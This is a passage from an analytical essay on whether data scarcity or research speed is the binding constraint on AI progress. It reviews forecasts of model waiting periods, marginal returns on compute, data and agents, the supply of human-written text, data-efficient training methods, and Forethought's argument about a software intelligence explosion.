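Keeping new models out of research has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the forecasting model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later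 with a 60-day wait. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but it is still only a few months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These forecasts depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so they aren't independent evidence that it does. If researchers learned things from final training runs that they can't learn from smaller experiments, delaying a final run would set progress back by more than two or three days.

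## Deciding whether data or iteration speed is the binding constraint

Faster research helps a developer only if it leads to better models, and a shortage of data or compute could prevent that. To find its binding constraint, the developer can ask how much one more dollar spent on each input would improve its next model.

### What the next dollar buys

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to spare. It already spends $2 billion on training compute, so the money would buy 5% more compute. It spends $500 million on data, so the money would buy 20% more data, which is worth about 4% more effective compute if each extra 1% of data is worth 0.2%. The laboratory could instead buy tools and AI agents that make its research 10% faster. If its software normally improves threefold a year, a year of faster research would improve it by a factor of $3^{1.1}$, about 12% more than usual.

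| Use of the money | Assumed share of past growth | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 60% | 5% |
| Data | 25% | 4% |
| Faster research | None of its own | 12% |

Slow research is the binding constraint here, although growth accounting doesn't assign iteration speed a separate share. That could change within months if the new agents fill the queue for experiments. Another $100 million spent on agents might then speed up research by only 2%, which would be worth about 2% more effective compute, and training compute would be the better purchase.

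In general, the percentage gain per dollar from input $i$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\text{spending on } i}$$

where the elasticity $\varepsilon_i$ is the percentage gain from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics: a firm that gets the most for its money shifts its spending until this ratio is the same for every input. A well-run laboratory would therefore have no single binding constraint among the things it can freely buy. Its constraint would be something it can't get more of at the current price, or can't get in time, such as new human-written text or the result of a three-month experiment.

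We could infer what laboratories believe about these elasticities from their budgets, but Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of spending on data and none of spending on AI agents that do research. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently expects a lot from faster research, but the share must have started at 1% or less and may still be small.

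### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of text. It puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, counting only text good enough for training and allowing for reading it more than once. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

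In 2024, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, estimated that the internet's data was growing by 7% a year while the data used to train AI was tripling each year, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. Training sets typically contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). If the largest contained 20 trillion tokens at the start of 2026 and kept tripling every year, they would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

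The date also depends on how developers split their compute between model size and data. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens would take $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, about 29 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would take only three times the estimate, because the model would be much smaller. With compute growing fivefold a year, the larger run is about two years away and the smaller one about eight months. Both dates are probably too early, because the estimate for GPT-6 Astra includes all of its training compute, not just pretraining.

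### Training when text is scarce

Developers can also get more from the text they have by repeating it, rewriting it or changing how the model learns. These techniques all use extra compute, so how well they work determines how far compute can replace data.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, offer a direct test of what limits a training run. They measure its effective data as

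$$D_{\text{eff}} = D + \eta D'$$

where $D$ is new text, $D'$ is repeated or rewritten text, and $\eta$ is the value of a token of $D'$ compared with a new one. If more repeated or rewritten text still lowers the loss, the run is compute-bound. If only new text would help, it is data-bound. If neither would, the model is too small.

In one study, extra passes through the same text helped large models less than small ones. The study's fitted formula assumes a starting text of 20 tokens per parameter. Under that formula, repeating the text without limit helps a model with 600 million parameters at most as much as adding four times as much new text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the limit is about 1.5 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 600 million parameters. If it holds, leading laboratories are more likely than small ones to be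 limited by data.

The formula also implies that rewriting text doesn't help models with 7 billion parameters or more, which is harder to believe. The model that did the rewriting had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter models described earlier scored better when their training data included rewritten text, though that data differed in other ways too.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with new text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about five passes when the model read 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten when it read 300. Chai and Xiong also calculated that the best use of a fixed 500 million tokens was to train a 164-million-parameter model for 5.3 passes. Beyond that, using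 more compute for a larger model or more passes would raise the loss.

Qin and colleagues estimate that repeated text loses value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find that it gains value. Chai and Xiong's result deserves more weight because they read the value from measured training runs. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted curve, which can turn a tiny error in the loss into a large error in the value. The disagreement matters for leading developers, who often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but nobody has run the comparison on models as large as theirs.

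Better training methods can move these limits. Weight decay, for example, makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that strong weight decay reduced the measured harm from repetition by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens hidden. They estimate that this helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though each training step requires more compute.

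A much larger gain came from a project to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, with their predictions combined, learned as much from those tokens as a standard model would from a billion tokens. If training sets triple every year, a tenfold gain in data efficiency covers about two years of growth, and a 1.3-fold gain covers three months.

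Gains in data efficiency might also hold with more data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), as data increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate under three training recipes. If the rates are equal, a recipe that needs a fifth as much text in a small experiment will also need a fifth as much in a large one. The analysis is preliminary, and its fitted curves are noisy.

### Expert data, human learning and slow feedback

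Web text contains few step-by-step records of people doing skilled work, so laboratories pay for them. Epoch AI's Anson Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces and automatically marked tasks that models practise on. Mercor, a marketplace for expert workers, reportedly had annualised revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which cites that figure, such figures overstate what laboratories spend on expert work because they include the platforms' margins, less skilled work and revenue from other customers.

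Forethought also cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. At that rate, $1 billion buys 6.7 million hours, or about 3,300 people working full-time for a year. That is a lot of work, but it has to be spread across every profession the laboratory wants its models to learn.

People need far fewer examples than language models do. Forethought estimates that models learn from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes. A university-age adult has experienced about 350 million words, according to research cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), so 20 trillion tokens is about 57,000 times as much. According to the same paper, this comparison may mislead because people hear words in a rich setting and models see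 only text. Models also learn far more facts than any person does. A fairer test would measure how many examples a person and a model each need to learn one new job.

Some data also takes a long time to produce. A computer can test a program in seconds, but an experiment on living cells might take two weeks. A biologist can run thousands of these experiments at once, but even with faster coding, they can use the results to choose the next round only 26 times a year.

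### Faster research can produce better data

The opposing view is that good data is a product of research. Li and colleagues, for example, found their best filter for web pages by experiment, and a team that ran such tests twice as fast could have found it sooner. Forethought points out that running more tests doesn't require more data, because researchers can use the same data each time.

Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like the kind of progress automated researchers could make by training models on different versions of a dataset and seeing which version works best. If so, data's large share of software progress in Patel and Han's experiment isn't evidence that data is the binding constraint. Much of that progress came from searching the same web crawl more cleverly, and faster research would speed up that search.

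Filtering can only select from existing data, though, so it can't produce a record of how an accountant closes a company's books if nobody has published one. AI agents can write new practice tasks, but a model trained on them will learn the wrong lesson if the automatic marking is wrong, and finding out whether the tasks help requires another training run. Faster research therefore works best as a substitute for data when the raw material is plentiful and a computer can check the result.

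Ho also suggests that data improvements might need less additional training compute than scale-dependent methods do. If so, automated researchers might make rapid progress just by building better environments. But data improvements may also depend on scale, and nobody has tested this for reinforcement-learning tasks.

### Forethought's case that data will only slow things down

Forethought's article concludes that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In such an explosion, AI systems do AI research and software progress keeps accelerating without more compute. The article considers four objections.

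One objection is that AI would need millions of examples of every job. Forethought replies that AI researchers would first invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Collecting those examples would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Companies might refuse to share their records, but Forethought expects competition to push them to share, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

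Another objection is that AI progress has relied on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. But measured software progress doesn't establish the part about data, because analysts measure it in compute, and a method can save compute without saving data. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, does less arithmetic for each token but may need to train on just as many tokens. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from each example.

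The article treats the limits of human expertise as a more serious problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. Once models are better than the experts, AI will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because AI can produce better examples by thinking for longer.

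The last obstacle is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, answers and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, so AI might be worse at research on the replacement than on the transformer. It would have to write varied material about the new method itself or learn to manage without it.

Forethought argues that these last two obstacles lengthen each stage of progress by the same proportion. If one stage would have taken four months and the next one month, adding 50% to each makes them six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends on the percentage staying the same. If the stages would have taken four months and three months, and the added time grew from 50% to 150%, they would take six months and seven and a half months, and progress would slow down.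 The percentage might well grow as AI moves further from anything people have written about or can check.

Forethought also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research as well as people, because little data shows how good researchers choose what to study. The argument that data won't stop an explosion applies only after that point, so data could still be the binding constraint in 2026.

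### Can a data centre discover better ways to learn?

The reply about jobs depends on AI researchers inventing much more data-efficient learning while working only on digital tasks. Forethought's best argument for this is that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control, and human learning evolved for survival but also works for physics.

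These examples show that a learning method can transfer, but they are all successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often methods fail to transfer. AlphaZero also generated its own data by playing games with exact rules and a clear winner. The method carried over from chess to Go because AlphaZero could practice both games without limit, which isn't possible for the work of a hospital or a sales department.

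The Slowrun is a small test of the other half of the claim, that fast experiments can find data-efficient methods. Its tenfold gain took only a few weeks. But if people are 100,000 times more data-efficient than models, closing the gap would take five such gains that multiply fully. The later ones would probably be harder, and combining more models can't keep producing tenfold gains. The Slowrun also measured how well models predict text, which may be weak evidence of how well they can learn a job from a few examples.

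As a safeguard, Forethought sensibly proposes developing a learning method on some digital tasks, then testing it on very different ones and on a few real jobs. A method that worked on mathematics, unfamiliar games and accounting software would be a good candidate for office work. Researchers could still repeat tests on slow real-world tasks only a few times.

In a comment on the article, a reader also pointed out that research judgement depends on learning quickly from a few results as the field changes. If AI needs human-like learning before it can keep up good judgement, it can't rely on an intelligence explosion to produce that learning. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers before it learns as well as they do, by using its speed, numbers and knowledge to compensate. On present evidence, AI working inside a data centre can probably find large improvements in data efficiency,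 but the claim that it can match people across real jobs is still a forecast.

### Labour, compute and data in one model

Cunningham and colleagues join their two production functions, one for a model's capabilities and one for research, into a loop. Better algorithms make the next AI systems more capable, and those systems help improve the algorithms further. A shortage of human judgement or experiment compute can weaken this loop by limiting what more capable AI adds to research, and a shortage of good data can weaken it by limiting what better algorithms add to capability.

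Progress accelerates without more people or compute if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, assuming that both triple every year. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Their estimate of 6.5 means that a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

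The central elasticity, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point on that index. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

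The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort still triples, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so 9% would be enough. If AI only doubled productivity, the gain would be 4.4% per point, which is too low in either case. The calculation also has no separate figure for data, so a growing data shortage would appear only as a fall in the 6.5, as the same improvement in algorithms added fewer points.

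Tadepalli argues that the loop needs AI to do a growing share of research tasks and to do them with less and less compute. Each has its own rate of return, which must be above 1 for the loop to keep accelerating. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and the loop keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations. If a lack of data mainly keeps AI from learning new research tasks, it would have to reduce the 3.45 by more than two thirds before the share of tasks became a tighter limit than efficiency. But the 3.45 estimate comes from tests made up largely of software tasks, for which training data is unusually plentiful.

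Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, which could be the real constraint even for a laboratory with plenty of data and fast researchers. Forethought suggests that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some methods work best at large scale. Halving Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 would put it well below the level needed for acceleration. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but classes it as a compute bottleneck.

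### Different fields and different developers

Cunningham and colleagues also allow for progress to accelerate in only some fields. AI might get much better at optimising algorithms, which computers can check, without improving as quickly at most economically valuable work. In that case, their model has two kinds of capability, and only the narrow kind, such as optimising algorithms, feeds back into research.

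In mathematics and programming, developers can generate problems and check many answers automatically, so compute and research speed are more likely to be the constraints. In biology, much of the useful data doesn't exist until someone runs an experiment, and faster AI reasoning doesn't make the experiment finish sooner. Office work is in between. Much of the data exists, but in private files, and experts often disagree about what counts as a good report or a wise decision. More data would probably help most in office work, especially if it records how people did the work as well as the documents they produced.

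The constraint also differs between developers. A developer with little compute, training on a few trillion tokens, can still find more public text, so it is more likely to be short of chips than of data. A leading laboratory approaching the limit of public text has more reason to pay for expert data. A company with years of private records may have all the data it needs for its own field but lack the researchers to use it. Even within one laboratory, the pretraining team may be short of new text while the team that trains coding agents waits for experiments to finish.

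### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from giving similar teams more of one input while holding the rest fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning extra researchers or experiment compute, or using AI labour in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Also asking them about twice the expert data would cover all three candidates.

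Other observations could separate the two views without access to a laboratory's budget:

| Observation | If data is the constraint | If iteration speed is the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents make research much faster | Fields with little data barely improve | Most fields improve, including those without new expert data |
| A laboratory trains one model on AI-written tasks and another on expert-written ones | The expert-written tasks give clearly better results | The results are similar |
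| A laboratory trains a model heavily on one kind of work | The model improves little at other work | The gains carry over to other work |
| Developers try data-efficient training at large scale | The gains shrink | The gains persist |
| Laboratories get faster research tools | They keep paying more for each hour of expert work | They replace much of that work with their own experiments |

No single row is decisive. For example, laboratories might pay experts more because their budgets have grown, and a shortage of compute could stop faster research from improving models. Comparing AI-written tasks with expert-written ones would be most informative, because a laboratory could hold the starting model, learning method and compute fixed. The laboratory should repeat the test in a field such as law or medicine, since a good result in programming would show only that faster research can replace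 expert data where answers are easy to check.
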